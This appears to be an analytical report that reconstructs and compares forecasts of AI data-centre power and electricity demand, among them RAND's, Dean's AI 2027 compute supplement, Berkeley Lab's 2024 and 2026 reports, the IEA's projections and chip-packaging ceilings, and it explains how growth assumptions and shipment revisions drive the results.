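End of 2030: 66.6 + 49.1 + 83.5 + 142 = 341 GW

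Both later totals are within 5% of RAND's. If total capacity grew by 70% a year instead, it would reach only 53 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and 258 gigawatts at the end of 2030. RAND therefore probably applied the rate to yearly additions, which makes sense because the rate describes growth in production.

EPRI applied the same 70% growth rate to total capacity for five years, starting from 10 gigawatts, and got 140 gigawatts for 2030, less than half of RAND's figure. RAND started from the same capacity, so nearly all of the difference comes from what each organisation applied the rate to and how many years it counted.

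RAND's caveats mostly concern electricity supply. Connecting to the grid takes four to seven years in places such as Virginia, and data centres struggle to get local permits for backup generators. The projection is therefore of the power the chips would need, which may be more than utilities can deliver. RAND also projected that one training run could need 1 gigawatt in a single location by 2028 and 8 gigawatts by 2030, but it did so by extending the trend in training compute rather than chip supply. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected about 9 gigawatts for 2030 by extending the growth in the largest clusters' power needs, which had doubled every year.

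*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, says that AI data centres may need "up to" 327 gigawatts by 2030. That figure comes from the middle of the range for growth in chip production, so it is not the upper bound that "up to" suggests. At the top of the range, where production doubles every year, the reconstruction above gives 641 gigawatts.

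### RAND's figures for 2025 and 2027

RAND's starting point and its forecast for 2025 add up to about 21 gigawatts at the end of that year. The chips sold by then would need 24 to 30 gigawatts, so the projection was 12% to 30% too low as a forecast of deliveries. It may have been right as a forecast of chips in operation. If chips are put to use one or two quarters after they are sold, 60% to 80% of the computing power sold was running, which would need 14 to 24 gigawatts. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index gives 29.6 gigawatts for 2025. The Index also gives the same growth rate as Epoch AI, 3.3-fold a year, so it probably used the same data and adds little as a check.

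To reach 68 gigawatts at the end of 2027, the world would have to add 38 to 44 gigawatts in two years. EPRI calculates that $371 billion, the most that large cloud companies were expected to spend on AI data centres in 2025, would pay for about 10 gigawatts. Half the money would buy about 5 million B200 chips, which need close to 2 kilowatts each. At that price, adding 38 to 44 gigawatts would cost $1.4 trillion to $1.6 trillion and provide room for 19 to 22 million B200s, chips included. Companies would have to spend about twice $371 billion in each of the two years.

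This is a lot of money, but it does not require chip sales to grow quickly. Chips sold in 2025 added roughly 14 to 18 gigawatts of demand, depending on the overhead. To reach 68 gigawatts, annual additions would have to grow by about 4% a year with the higher overhead, or 33% with the lower one. The computing power sold each quarter has lately grown 2.5-fold a year. If that continued while efficiency improved 1.4-fold a year, total demand would reach 95 to 120 gigawatts by the end of 2027. RAND's 68 gigawatts therefore looks more likely to be too low than too high as a forecast of chips delivered.

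OpenAI forecasts that it will have "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027. Epoch AI uses 12 gigawatts as an example. If OpenAI kept its present 10–15% share of the world's AI computing power, 12 gigawatts would imply a world total of 80 to 120 gigawatts. But OpenAI has been growing faster than the industry, and if its share rose to 18%, the implied total would be close to RAND's figure.

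Shortages of memory and power could keep the total down. According to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a shortage of high-bandwidth memory will probably last until at least the end of 2027. The agency also found that supply chains for energy equipment had tightened. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) lists permitting and grid connections among the obstacles in the United States. A lack of memory would reduce the number of chips sold, but a lack of power would leave sold chips unused in warehouses, and a forecast based on sales would still count them toward power demand.

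### The AI 2027 compute forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems become vastly more capable than people within three years. Its supplement on computing does not depend on most of that story. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated that the world's stock of AI chips would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. He split the growth into two parts:

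1.65 (production of chips) × 1.35 (speed for a given chip area) ≈ 2.23

Dean assumed that factories would double their packaging and memory capacity every year but lose part of the gain because new chips are harder to make. He divided the doubling by 1.2 to estimate that production would grow about 1.65-fold a year. His estimate was slightly higher than the 1.6-fold growth that TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix expected, because both had expanded about 2.5-fold in 2024.

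His production figures measure silicon area in H100-sized units, so one large chip can count as two or more. He expected Nvidia's Rubin chip to be six times as fast as the H100 and to have 2.4 times the area. That is a 2.5-fold gain in speed for the same area, or about 1.35-fold a year over three years.

This makes his two rates hard to compare with published ones. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports Epoch AI's finding that the number of chips in leading clusters and the speed of each chip have both grown 1.6-fold a year since 2019. Dean counts the growing size of chips as growth in production, while Epoch AI counts it as growth in speed, so his apparent match on numbers and underestimate of speed may reflect this difference. The combined growth is safer to compare, and Dean's 2.25-fold a year is lower than the 2.5-fold that Epoch AI measured for the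 leading clusters.

Epoch AI estimates that worldwide growth has been even faster, at 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The table compares Dean's forecast with the stock implied by Epoch AI's sales estimates, and shows power calculated at both overheads.

| End of year | Dean: stock, in H100-equivalents | Dean: power | Epoch AI: chips sold, in H100-equivalents | Power of chips sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
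| 2024 | 8.5 million | 9 GW | 6.7 million | 9–12 GW |
| 2025 | 18 million | 15 GW | 20 million | 24–30 GW |
| 2026 | 40 million | 29 GW | – | – |
| 2027 | 100 million | 62 GW | – | – |

Dean's forecast of the 2025 chip stock came within about 10% of the total chips sold, but only because a high starting point offset a low growth forecast. He expected the stock to grow 2.1-fold in 2025, but it roughly tripled. His higher starting point may not be an error, since he included an estimated 2 million H100-equivalents from before 2023, while Epoch AI's sales data begin in 2022. He also removed chips after about four years, while the sales total keeps them. The gap in growth is too wide for these differences to explain. He forecast 11 million new H100-equivalents for 2025, and companies sold about 13.3 million.

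The stock would have to grow 2.24-fold a year to go from 20 million at the end of 2025 to Dean's 100 million at the end of 2027, almost exactly the rate he started with. If sales instead keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock passes 50 million by the end of 2026 and reaches about 140 million a year later.

Dean's power forecast was less accurate than his chip forecast. He forecast 15 gigawatts for 18 million H100-equivalents in 2025, or about 0.8 kilowatts each, but the chips sold would need 1.2 to 1.5 kilowatts each. The gap is mostly due to overhead. Dean assumed that an H100 needs 1,000 watts at the data-centre level, while Epoch AI's usual allowances raise the chip's 700 watts to almost 1,400. A delay before installation would not explain the gap, because it would reduce the number of chips and the gigawatts together.

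Dean's forecast of 62 gigawatts for 2027 may still turn out about right. If the average efficiency of the chip stock improved by 40% a year for two years, 100 million H100-equivalents would need 60 to 77 gigawatts.

Dean also forecast training runs, by multiplying the world's stock by a leading company's share and by the part of its chips that it uses for training. For a run from July 2025 to February 2026 the calculation goes:

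18 million × 9% × 40% ≈ 650,000 H100-equivalents

Dean's assumptions give the leading company about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Using 40% of them on one model for eight months, at about 30% utilisation, would provide 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Grok 4, the largest known training run as of mid-2026, used about an eighth of that. A hardware shortage does not explain the gap, because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI already had slightly more than 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The assumption that a company would use 40% of its chips on one model for eight months is weaker than the estimate of how many chips it has.

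Dean expected growth in chip production to slow after 2027, from 1.65-fold to around 1.25-fold a year, as AI chips took up more of TSMC's wafers. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on his work, attributes a 2025 estimate of 435 gigawatts by 2030 to the AI Futures Project. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Dean's figures. His total rises by 33 gigawatts in 2027, and if each later year added 1.25 times as much as the one before, the total for 2030 would be only about 220 gigawatts. *Compute Forecast* assumes that growth in computing power has already slowed to around 2.2-fold a year and will fall to 1.25-fold by 2031. It predicts that the main constraint will be extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on advanced chips.

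### What a small change in growth does

All of these forecasts compound a growth rate, so a small error in the rate becomes a large one in the result. The table starts with 10 gigawatts and covers five years. In the middle column, total capacity grows at the stated rate. In the right-hand column, data centres add 10 gigawatts in the first year, and the yearly addition grows at that rate.

| Growth per year | Total capacity grows | Yearly additions grow |
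|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 37 GW | 100 GW |
| 1.5-fold | 76 GW | 142 GW |
| 1.6-fold | 105 GW | 168 GW |
| 1.7-fold | 142 GW | 199 GW |
| 1.8-fold | 189 GW | 234 GW |
| 2-fold | 320 GW | 320 GW |

Raising annual growth from 1.6-fold to 1.7-fold increases the yearly multiplier by about 6% and total capacity after five years by 35%. Few forecasters could claim to know the growth of chip production to within 6%. The 2024 estimate that RAND used ranged from 1.3-fold to 2-fold. The reconstruction of RAND's projection gives 138 gigawatts for the end of 2030 at the low end of that range and 641 gigawatts at the high end.

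The gap between the columns is widest where growth is slow. An EPRI comparison of four growth rates, all starting from 10 gigawatts, shows this gap. Its lowest rate, 5%, leads to 60 gigawatts in 2030, although 10 gigawatts growing by 5% a year would reach only about 13. The 5% is the growth in annual investment, which already pays for about 10 new gigawatts a year, while the 64% and 70% rates are growth in total capacity. For investment growing 40% a year, EPRI gives 100 gigawatts. But its footnote starts with 14 gigawatts added in 2025 and increases the additions by 40% a year through 2029, which would bring the total to 163.

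Over time, an error in the starting level matters less relative to an error in the growth rate. Using an overhead of 2.5 instead of 1.97 raises every year's power estimate by 27%. Annual growth of 1.78-fold instead of 1.7-fold has about the same effect after five years. Measuring overheads more carefully would therefore help a forecast of next year's demand, but the growth rate matters more for a forecast of 2030.

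Growth may also slow. If the stock of 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 grows 2.2-fold a year, it will reach about 1 billion by the end of 2030. If annual growth instead declines linearly from 2.2-fold in 2026 to 1.25-fold in 2031, roughly as Europe 2031 projects, the stock will be about 380 million at the end of 2030. At the end of 2027, the two projections differ by only 9%, which is less than the uncertainty in Epoch AI's chip counts.

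## Counting the machines in service: shipment forecasts and their revisions

De Vries counted one year's servers and RAND extended a growth rate. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, counts every machine in service and estimates how heavily each one is used. Its *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used this method at the request of Congress to forecast the electricity use of American data centres in 2028. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) updated the forecast in June 2026 and extended it to 2030. Both forecasts depend on commercial estimates of how many servers and chips manufacturers will ship, and those estimates changed a great deal between the two reports.

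### The installed-base model

The researchers first count the machines in service at the end of each year:

machines in service = last year's machines + this year's shipments − this year's retirements

They assume that all servers of a given type retire at the same age. With a five-year lifetime, for example, servers shipped in 2025 retire in 2030.

Next they estimate how much power each machine draws on average. They treat an AI server as either working or idle:

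average power = share of time working × working power + share of time idle × idle power

Finally, they convert power into electricity use, adding cooling and other overheads through the PUE:

electricity per year = machines in service × average power × 8,760 hours × PUE

They do this for each type of server, storage device and network switch and add up the results. Counting equipment avoids a weakness of some utility forecasts, which include planned data centres whose owners have not yet chosen an electricity supplier.

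Nvidia's DGX H100, with a rated power of 10.2 kilowatts, can serve as an example. Shehabi and colleagues set working power at 70% of rated power and idle power at 20%, and they assume that a server used for training works 80% of the time:

Working power: 0.70 × 10.2 kW = 7.14 kW

Idle power: 0.20 × 10.2 kW = 2.04 kW

Average power: 0.80 × 7.14 kW + 0.20 × 2.04 kW = 6.12 kW

Electricity per year: 6.12 kW × 8,760 hours × 1.145 ≈ 61,400 kWh

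The 1.145 is Smith and colleagues' estimate of the average PUE for American AI sites in 2024. The same server would need about 102,000 kWh if it ran at its full rated power all year, 
so the model's estimate is 40% lower.

The 70% comes from measurements of eight-GPU H100 servers. In the tests that Shehabi and colleagues collected, average power ranged from 4.6 kilowatts for an image-recognition model to 7.8 kilowatts for a language model with 13 billion parameters. They estimated 7.9 kilowatts, or 78% of rated power, for training that keeps the chips fully busy. They chose 70% because commercial servers run a mix of jobs, some of them less demanding. An idle server in the same measurements drew about 18% of its rated power.

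Smith and colleagues use "utilisation" to mean the share of time a server is working, while in the formula for training compute it means the share of peak arithmetic speed that the chips achieve. In their model, a server in the middle of a training run counts as almost 100% utilised even if its chips achieve only 40% of their peak speed.

Retirements matter because the forecast shipments grow fairly slowly. If shipments grow 20% a year, close to what the researchers' data imply, and machines last five years, the oldest year's deliveries make up 13% of the machines in service. The researchers therefore need a good estimate of how long machines last, but the evidence conflicts. Smith and colleagues cite a Google engineer who expected AI chips to last one to three years, and Google's statement that its eight-year-old TPUs are still in use. In 2024 the laboratory assumed that AI servers last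 as long as ordinary ones, which by then was 5.7 years, while the update assumes 5 years.

### The December 2024 forecast

Shehabi and colleagues estimated that American data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. They forecast 325 to 580 TWh for 2028.

The researchers based the two ends of that range on two forecasts from the market research firm IDC. The low end uses IDC's 2023 forecast of GPU shipments, which would mean 8 million AI servers in data centres in 2028. The high end uses IDC's 2024 forecast, which expected many more GPUs after a surge in AI activity in the second half of that year and would mean 12 million servers. The researchers also varied working power between 60% and 80% of rated power, along with the share of time that servers work and the efficiency of cooling. They used all the high values for the high end and all the low values for the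 low end.

Both IDC forecasts estimate what manufacturers will sell, not the most they could make, so neither end of the range is a bound set by hardware supply.

### What changed by June 2026

Smith and colleagues now estimate that data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, at the low end of the range in the earlier report. They also lowered their figures for previous years. Their reported growth of 14% between 2023 and 2024 implies about 168 TWh for 2023 instead of 176. The estimates fell mainly because IDC reduced its count of the GPUs shipped in 2023 and 2024. The researchers also lowered their estimate of how much power AI servers draw when running trained models for users.

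Shipment data are therefore uncertain even for past years. The new count may still be too high. It gives just over 7 million AI chips for 2024, of which 73%, or about 5.1 million, were GPUs, mostly H100s and H200s. Even if H100s and H200s made up only just over half of those GPUs, the United States would have received about 2.6 million of them in one year. But Nvidia's total for H100s and H200s shipped outside China, from their launch through October 2025, was 4 million. It is possible but seems unlikely that two-thirds of these went to one country in one year. IDC may have counted some smaller GPUs in a way that explains the difference.

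For 2028, the update's main forecast is 464 TWh, close to the middle of the earlier range of 325 to 580. Several large changes roughly offset each other. The new forecast has fewer GPUs, and the servers that run trained models are less busy. But the newer chips draw more power, and the update includes custom AI chips such as Google's TPUs, which the 2024 report left out. Custom chips made up 27% of the AI chips shipped in 2024. The researchers assume that all the custom chips shipped worldwide go to the United States, because IDC has no separate American figure. Google runs some of its TPUs abroad, so this assumption makes the American total too high by an unknown amount.

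Smith and colleagues count an NVL72 rack as 18 servers. On this basis, manufacturers shipped more than 1.5 million servers with AI chips to the United States in 2024 and are forecast to ship 4.4 million in 2030. The servers shipped in 2024 had fewer than five chips each on average.

### Why unit forecasts fell while revenue forecasts rose

Between the two reports, analysts cut some forecasts of the number of AI chips shipped in 2030 by as much as half. But they raised their revenue forecasts substantially between the middle and the end of 2025.

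Analysts usually forecast revenue first and then divide it by an average price, much as Epoch AI does for past sales. An invented example shows how the two forecasts can move in opposite directions:

First forecast: $100 billion ÷ $25,000 per chip = 4 million chips

Revised forecast: $120 billion ÷ $43,000 per chip ≈ 2.8 million chips

The prices are Epoch AI's estimates for an H100 and a B300. Revenue rises by 20% and the number of chips falls by 30%. The chips' total rated power rises by 40%, from 2.8 to 3.9 gigawatts, because each B300 is rated at 1,400 watts and each H100 at 700. Multiplying the new chip count by the old power per chip would wrongly give a 30% fall in electricity demand.

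Part of the cut in unit forecasts comes from this shift towards fewer, more powerful chips, and part comes from a change in what analysts count. Nvidia releases new chips so quickly that nobody can know the specifications and prices of its 2030 chips. IDC told the researchers that it now forecasts advanced GPUs as B300-equivalents, based on the number and size of the silicon dies in each chip, so a future GPU with twice as much silicon as a B300 counts as two.

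IDC chose the B300-equivalent as its unit because the supply of dies currently limits sales. If Nvidia puts more silicon into each chip, it gets fewer chips from the same wafers, but the number of B300-equivalents stays the same. The unit is also convenient for forecasting electricity use, because a chip's power rises with the area of its silicon. Making a chip faster without using more silicon raises its value in H100-equivalents but not in B300-equivalents.

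The researchers assume that the power draw of advanced GPUs will stay almost constant after 2026, with a small allowance for additional memory. Their forecast will be too low if future chips draw more power per unit of silicon area.

Smith and colleagues warn that shipment forecasts are especially uncertain beyond the six months to two years for which customers have placed orders. Smith (2025) was somewhat more confident in a January 2025 presentation, *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, suggesting that forecasts for three or four years could draw on chip orders and data centres under construction, and calling longer ones "much more speculative". By either standard, a forecast for 2030 made with data from late 2025 goes well beyond what orders can support.

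### How busy AI servers are

In 2024 the researchers assumed that servers used for inference (running trained models) work 40% of the time. The update lowers this to about 20% in 2030, after several industry experts said the earlier figure was too high. A company needs enough servers for peak use, so many sit idle at night and other quiet times. The experts thought inference servers might be about as busy as the ordinary servers that companies run for themselves, so the update uses the laboratory's existing estimates for those servers.

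For a DGX H100 used for inference, the change lowers average power by a quarter:

At 40%: 0.40 × 7.14 kW + 0.60 × 2.04 kW = 4.08 kW

At 20%: 0.20 × 7.14 kW + 0.80 × 2.04 kW = 3.06 kW

No one has published measurements that could settle which assumption is better. Google's claim of "100% utilization" for its old TPUs seems to contradict the lower assumption, but Google may only mean that every chip has a customer, even if that customer isn't always using it.

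The server in the example is idle 80% of the time and uses more electricity idling than working (1.63 of the 3.06 kilowatts), so idle power matters a great deal. Some experts told the researchers that idle AI servers in commercial use might draw as much as 50% of their rated power, because operators keep them ready to respond quickly. A hardware designer at a large chip company thought 20% was right but could not confirm that it holds after customers change the settings. The researchers kept 20% for their main forecast and also tested 30%.

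Inference should also take up a larger share of the work. Smith and colleagues assume that training accounts for about 35% of AI servers' power in 2024 and 20% in 2030. At these shares, the average AI server in 2030 works 32% of the time and draws 36% of its rated power. If idle servers draw 30% of their rated power and inference servers work 30% of the time, the average server draws 46%, which is 28% more and matches the increase that Smith and colleagues report.

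### The forecast for 2030

The main forecast for 2030, which the researchers call the Reference Case, is 649 TWh, or 11.8% of expected US electricity use. They also calculated four alternatives that each change one part of the forecast, and two that combine the changes.

| Scenario | Change from the Reference Case | Electricity use in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference Case | – | 649 TWh |
| Consolidated Deployment | 15% fewer AI chips | 578 TWh |
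| Low Accelerator Lifetime | AI servers last 4 years instead of 5 | 590 TWh |
| High ASIC | 15% more custom AI chips | 664 TWh |
| High Inference Energy | Idle power 30% instead of 20%; inference servers work 30% of the time instead of 20% | 782 TWh |
| Combined low | Fewer chips, 4-year lifetime, training servers work 75% of the time instead of 80% | 521 TWh |
| Combined high | More custom chips, 5.5-year lifetime, higher inference energy, training servers work 85% of the time | 843 TWh |

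The High Inference Energy scenario produces the largest single change. It has the same number of servers as the Reference Case, but they run differently, which adds 133 TWh to annual consumption. The required grid connections stay at an estimated 148 gigawatts. The researchers' estimate assumes that data centres use half of their connection capacity on average, and in this scenario they would use more of it. A planner can therefore largely ignore this uncertainty when deciding how many power lines to build, but not when estimating fuel consumption.

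### What happens when every extreme is combined

Suppose a forecast multiplies five numbers, each of which could be 10% too high or too low. If all five are 10% too high, the forecast is 61% too high, because 1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61. If all five are 10% too low, it is 41% too low. But if the errors are independent, they will probably partly cancel, and a typical combined error is only about 22% (10% times the square root of five). Adding more uncertain numbers widens the range between the extremes much faster than the range of likely results.

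The combined high scenario for 2030 raises five inputs at once. If each had a one-in-ten chance of being at least that high and they were independent, the chance of all five would be one in 100,000. Smith and colleagues call the combined range a "stress test" and consider it unlikely that all the inputs would reach their extremes together. If independent errors are allowed to offset one another, the range narrows from 521–843 TWh to about 560–790 TWh. The upper end doesn't fall by much because the assumptions about inference account for 133 of the 194 TWh between the Reference Case and the combined high scenario.

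The inputs may not be independent, however. If demand for AI exceeds the supply of chips, companies have reasons to keep old servers for longer, run all their servers harder and order more custom chips, all of which raise electricity use. In a slump they would do the opposite. If so, the combined scenarios are more likely than the one-in-100,000 figure implies, although nobody has measured how strongly the inputs move together.

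Total use could also exceed the combined high scenario's 843 TWh. That scenario has no more GPUs than the Reference Case, and GPUs are most of the AI chips. Comparing the scenarios in the table suggests that 15% more GPUs would add about 56 TWh to the Reference Case. The combined high scenario also excludes the highest idle power that the experts mentioned. If inference servers idled at 50% of their rated power and everything else stayed as in the Reference Case, total use would be around 880 TWh.

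An actual ceiling for the same machines would assume that every AI server runs at its rated power all year. The average AI server in the Reference Case draws 36% of its rated power, so the servers' electricity use would rise from about 357 TWh to nearly 1,000 TWh. Including the additional cooling and the rest of the equipment, data centres would use roughly 1,400 TWh. The 843 TWh figure is well below this ceiling, though the ceiling is useless as a prediction.

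Even the 1,400 TWh figure depends on IDC's shipment forecast, which is quite cautious. It has AI chip shipments rising from 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030, or 18% a year. If power per chip doubles over that period, as it did between the H100 and the B300, the rated power of the chips shipped each year grows by about a third annually, whereas RAND assumed 70%. The update tests a 15% cut in shipments, although analysts had just cut some unit forecasts by up to half, and it doesn't test an increase in GPU shipments. Smith and colleagues say they model current trends and leave out sudden changes in supply chains, regulation or the availability of power because any numbers for these would be speculation.

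### The International Energy Agency's lower forecast

The International Energy Agency's April 2025 forecast uses much the same method. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, the key input is the industry's near-term projections of server shipments, which the agency assesses against demand and supply constraints. The agency expected American data centres to use about 240 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, an increase of 130%. Breakthrough Energy's *The U.S. and China drive data center power consumption* gives the 2030 total as 425 TWh, which Smith and colleagues round to 430.

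Berkeley Lab's Reference Case is about 50% higher than the IEA's forecast, but the two start from nearly the same level in 2024, with the IEA's figures implying about 185 TWh and Berkeley Lab's 192 TWh. Almost all of the gap therefore comes from growth, which averages 15% a year in the IEA's forecast and 22% in Berkeley Lab's. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to assumptions about shipments of servers and AI chips, and note that their data are newer.

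Newer data may not fully explain the difference, because the IEA has since updated its own forecast and raised its figure for world data centre electricity use in 2030 only from 945 to 950 TWh. Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh for the United States would be 68% of the new total, whereas the US share was 45% in the IEA's original forecast. If Berkeley Lab is right about the United States and the IEA's original forecast is right about everywhere else, the world total will be about 1,170 TWh.

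Worldwide electricity use by data centres grew 17% in 2025 to 485 TWh, in line with the IEA's projection. This is only one year of data, however, and use by AI-focused data centres, still a minority of the total, grew 50%. The longer these centres outpace the rest, the more they will raise the overall growth rate. The IEA now considers rapid growth over the next few years less likely, because of shortages in chip manufacturing and energy equipment, but high growth after 2030 more likely.

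Unlike Berkeley Lab, the IEA handles uncertainty by describing alternative futures and choosing assumptions that fit together in each. In its Lift-Off Case, companies adopt AI faster and supply chains cope better, and the world's data centres use more than 1,700 TWh in 2035. In its Headwinds Case, slow adoption and local bottlenecks hold consumption at around 700 TWh. There can be a reason for such assumptions to move together, which avoids the main objection to combining every extreme. But the agency has to decide which futures to describe, and it doesn't claim that consumption must fall within the range of its cases.

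### The 2007 forecast and its check in 2011

An older American forecast was wrong in the other direction. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency told Congress that data centres would use almost twice as much electricity in 2010 as in 2005 if current trends continued. *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency* (Brown, Masanet and colleagues, 2007) built on Koomey's estimates of server electricity use, which relied on IDC's count of machines in service (Koomey, 2008). Several of the researchers who prepared it later worked on the 2024 report.

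Four years later, Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher who co-wrote the report, compared IDC's February 2007 forecast with IDC's later data in *Growth in Data Center Electricity Use 2005 to 2010* (2011). Most servers were inexpensive machines known as volume servers. IDC had expected the United States to have 15.4 million of them in 2010, but its later estimate was 11.5 million, so the forecast was 34% too high. The number of volume servers grew 19% from 2005 to 2010 instead of the expected 56%.

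Koomey reconstructed the forecast of data centre electricity use at 107.9 TWh and estimated actual use at 67.1 to 85.6 TWh, so the forecast was 26% to 61% too high. He expected the true figure to fall within that range. The midpoint is 36% above 2005 use, while the forecast was nearly double 2005 use.

The ends of this range differ mainly in the assumed electricity use per server. For the upper end, Koomey assumed it kept growing as it had between 2000 and 2005. For the lower end, he assumed no growth, because the industry had begun to focus much more on efficiency. He also used an average PUE of 1.92 for the upper end and 1.83 for the lower, compared with 2.0 in the forecast.

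By a rough calculation from Koomey's tables, replacing only the forecast number of servers with the later count lowers the forecast by about 19 TWh. That is more than four-fifths of the 22 TWh error at the upper end of the range, slightly less than half of the 41 TWh error at the lower end, and about 60% of the error at the midpoint. Koomey's conclusion that the number of servers mattered more than efficiency is therefore probably right, although it depends on how much electricity each server actually used.

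The distinction between fewer servers and better efficiency is also not clear-cut. Koomey attributed the lower number of servers to the 2008 financial crisis, the economic slowdown that followed and virtualisation, which lets one physical server do the work of several. Virtualisation reduces the electricity needed for the same work, but it appears in the model as fewer servers, not as lower electricity use per server. The crisis reduced demand for servers, and knowing how many servers the factories could build would not have helped anyone predict that drop.

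IDC did better over a shorter period. In January 2010 it forecast that customers in the United States would receive 2.5 million volume servers that year. The actual number was about 2.7 million, so the forecast was 6% too low.

IDC's count probably missed some of the servers that were switched on but doing no useful work, which reportedly made up between 10% and 30% of the servers in many data centres. It also left out the servers that Google built for itself, though Koomey estimated that Google accounted for less than 1% of the world's data-centre electricity.

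Later researchers kept revising estimates for past years. In 2016 Berkeley Lab put American data-centre electricity use in 2014 at about 70 TWh, but Shehabi and colleagues reduced this to about 60 in their 2024 report. One reason is that the 2016 report assumed the power of the largest servers would keep growing by 7% a year, reaching 20 kilowatts in 2020, while the 2024 report uses 10 kilowatts for every year.

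## Limits set by packaging, memory and wafer production

To estimate how many AI chips manufacturers could make, rather than how many they will sell, a forecaster has to consider the capacity of each stage of production. The stage that can supply the fewest chips limits output.

### From wafer to finished chip

An AI chip contains one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. TSMC makes most of them on wafers 30 centimetres across, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines from ASML. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory dies cut from their own wafers. TSMC then packages the chip by placing the logic and memory side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Interposers are also cut from wafers, so analysts measure packaging capacity in wafers per month.

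The same formula gives a maximum for each stage:

maximum number of chips = wafers × good chips per wafer × share of capacity available for AI

The number of good chips per wafer depends on how many fit on it and what share of them work (the yield). Epoch AI puts the yield of advanced logic dies at 50–85%, with larger dies failing more often. Packaging yields are 95–99% for CoWoS-S, the established version of TSMC's CoWoS packaging process. A failed package ruins the logic and memory inside it, so the limits set by wafer production and memory have to allow for packaging losses.

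For memory, it is easier to divide the total supply in gigabytes by the gigabytes in each chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and a B300 has 288, so the memory in one B300 is enough for 3.6 H100s. But a B300 counts as only about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so it uses about 40% more memory for the same computing power. As manufacturers put more memory into each chip, a memory limit expressed in H100-equivalents can fall even if memory production stays the same.

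### A ceiling from packaging capacity

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI uses industry analysts' estimates for the end of each year.

| End of year | CoWoS capacity, wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 90,000–110,000 |

Suppose packaging had been the only limit on chip sales in 2025. At the middle of each range, monthly capacity rose from 37,500 to 70,000 wafers during the year. If it rose steadily, TSMC could have packaged about 645,000 wafers in 2025. But chips enter packaging roughly eight weeks before the manufacturer sells them, so the chips sold in 2025 would have entered packaging in the twelve months from early November 2024, when capacity was lower. This reduces the total to about 590,000 wafers.

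De Vries-Gao cites an estimate by Morgan Stanley that one wafer yields 14 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Blackwell needs a more complex version of the process, CoWoS-L, whose yield Epoch AI puts somewhat below that of CoWoS-S. A yield of 95% is therefore slightly generous. Nearly all CoWoS capacity goes to AI chips, so the last factor in the formula is close to 1:

590,000 wafers × 14 chips × 0.95 ≈ 7.8 million chips

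7.8 million chips × 2.53 ≈ 20 million H100-equivalents

Companies sold about 13.3 million H100-equivalents in 2025, two-thirds of this ceiling. Part of the gap comes from chips that TSMC packaged but Nvidia could not sell. According to Epoch AI, American export rules left 600,000 to 700,000 H20s unsold in April 2025, and Nvidia reportedly had another 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of the year. About 29 of these Hopper-generation chips fit on a wafer, so together they took up roughly 47,000 wafers, or 8% of the year's capacity.

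The choice of chip matters more, because a wafer of Blackwells provides about 34 H100-equivalents, compared with only about 4 for a wafer of the weakened H20s. The 20 million figure is calculated as if TSMC packaged only Blackwells. Any ceiling on computing power has to be based on the chip that provides the most computing power per wafer, and actual output will usually be well below it.

### De Vries-Gao's 23 gigawatts

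In May 2025 de Vries-Gao estimated AI's electricity demand from packaging capacity because companies had stopped disclosing the data he needed. Google researchers had reported that machine learning used 10–15% of the company's energy from 2019 to 2021, but Google later described the distinction between AI and other computing as "not meaningful".

He started with analysts' estimates that TSMC could package 126,500 wafers in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024. Nvidia used 44% of this capacity in the first year and 48% in the second, and AMD used 8% and 10%. He then worked out how many interposers of each size fit on a wafer. For Nvidia in 2024, the calculation was:

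Hopper: 115,059 wafers × 29 = 3.34 million chips

Blackwell: 43,000 wafers × 7 = 0.30 million chips

He assumed that every Hopper package worked, since one estimate put the yield above 99%. For Blackwell, he halved Morgan Stanley's figure of 14 chips per wafer to be cautious, because Nvidia was having yield problems. Over the two years, Nvidia and AMD could have produced about 5.8 million chips with a combined rated power of 3.8 gigawatts.

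De Vries-Gao then extended the estimate from these chips to all AI systems:

All of TSMC's packaging customers: 3.8 GW ÷ 0.57 ≈ 6.7 GW

With the rest of each server: 6.7 GW × 1.79 ≈ 12.0 GW

Average demand with cooling: 12.0 GW × 0.65 × 1.2 ≈ 9.4 GW

The 0.57 is the share of packaging capacity that Nvidia and AMD used over the two years. The 0.65 is what he calls the utilisation rate, which he applies to rated power, and the 1.2 is the power usage effectiveness (PUE).

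TSMC planned to double its packaging capacity again in 2025. De Vries-Gao assumed that the power demand of newly made systems would double with it. His totals imply that systems made in 2024 accounted for about 6.8 of the 9.4 gigawatts, so those made in 2025 would add 13.6 gigawatts and bring the total to 23 by the end of the year. VU Amsterdam's summary of the study, *AI rapidly on its way to becoming the largest energy consumer* (2025), also gives 23 gigawatts as the level AI's consumption could reach.

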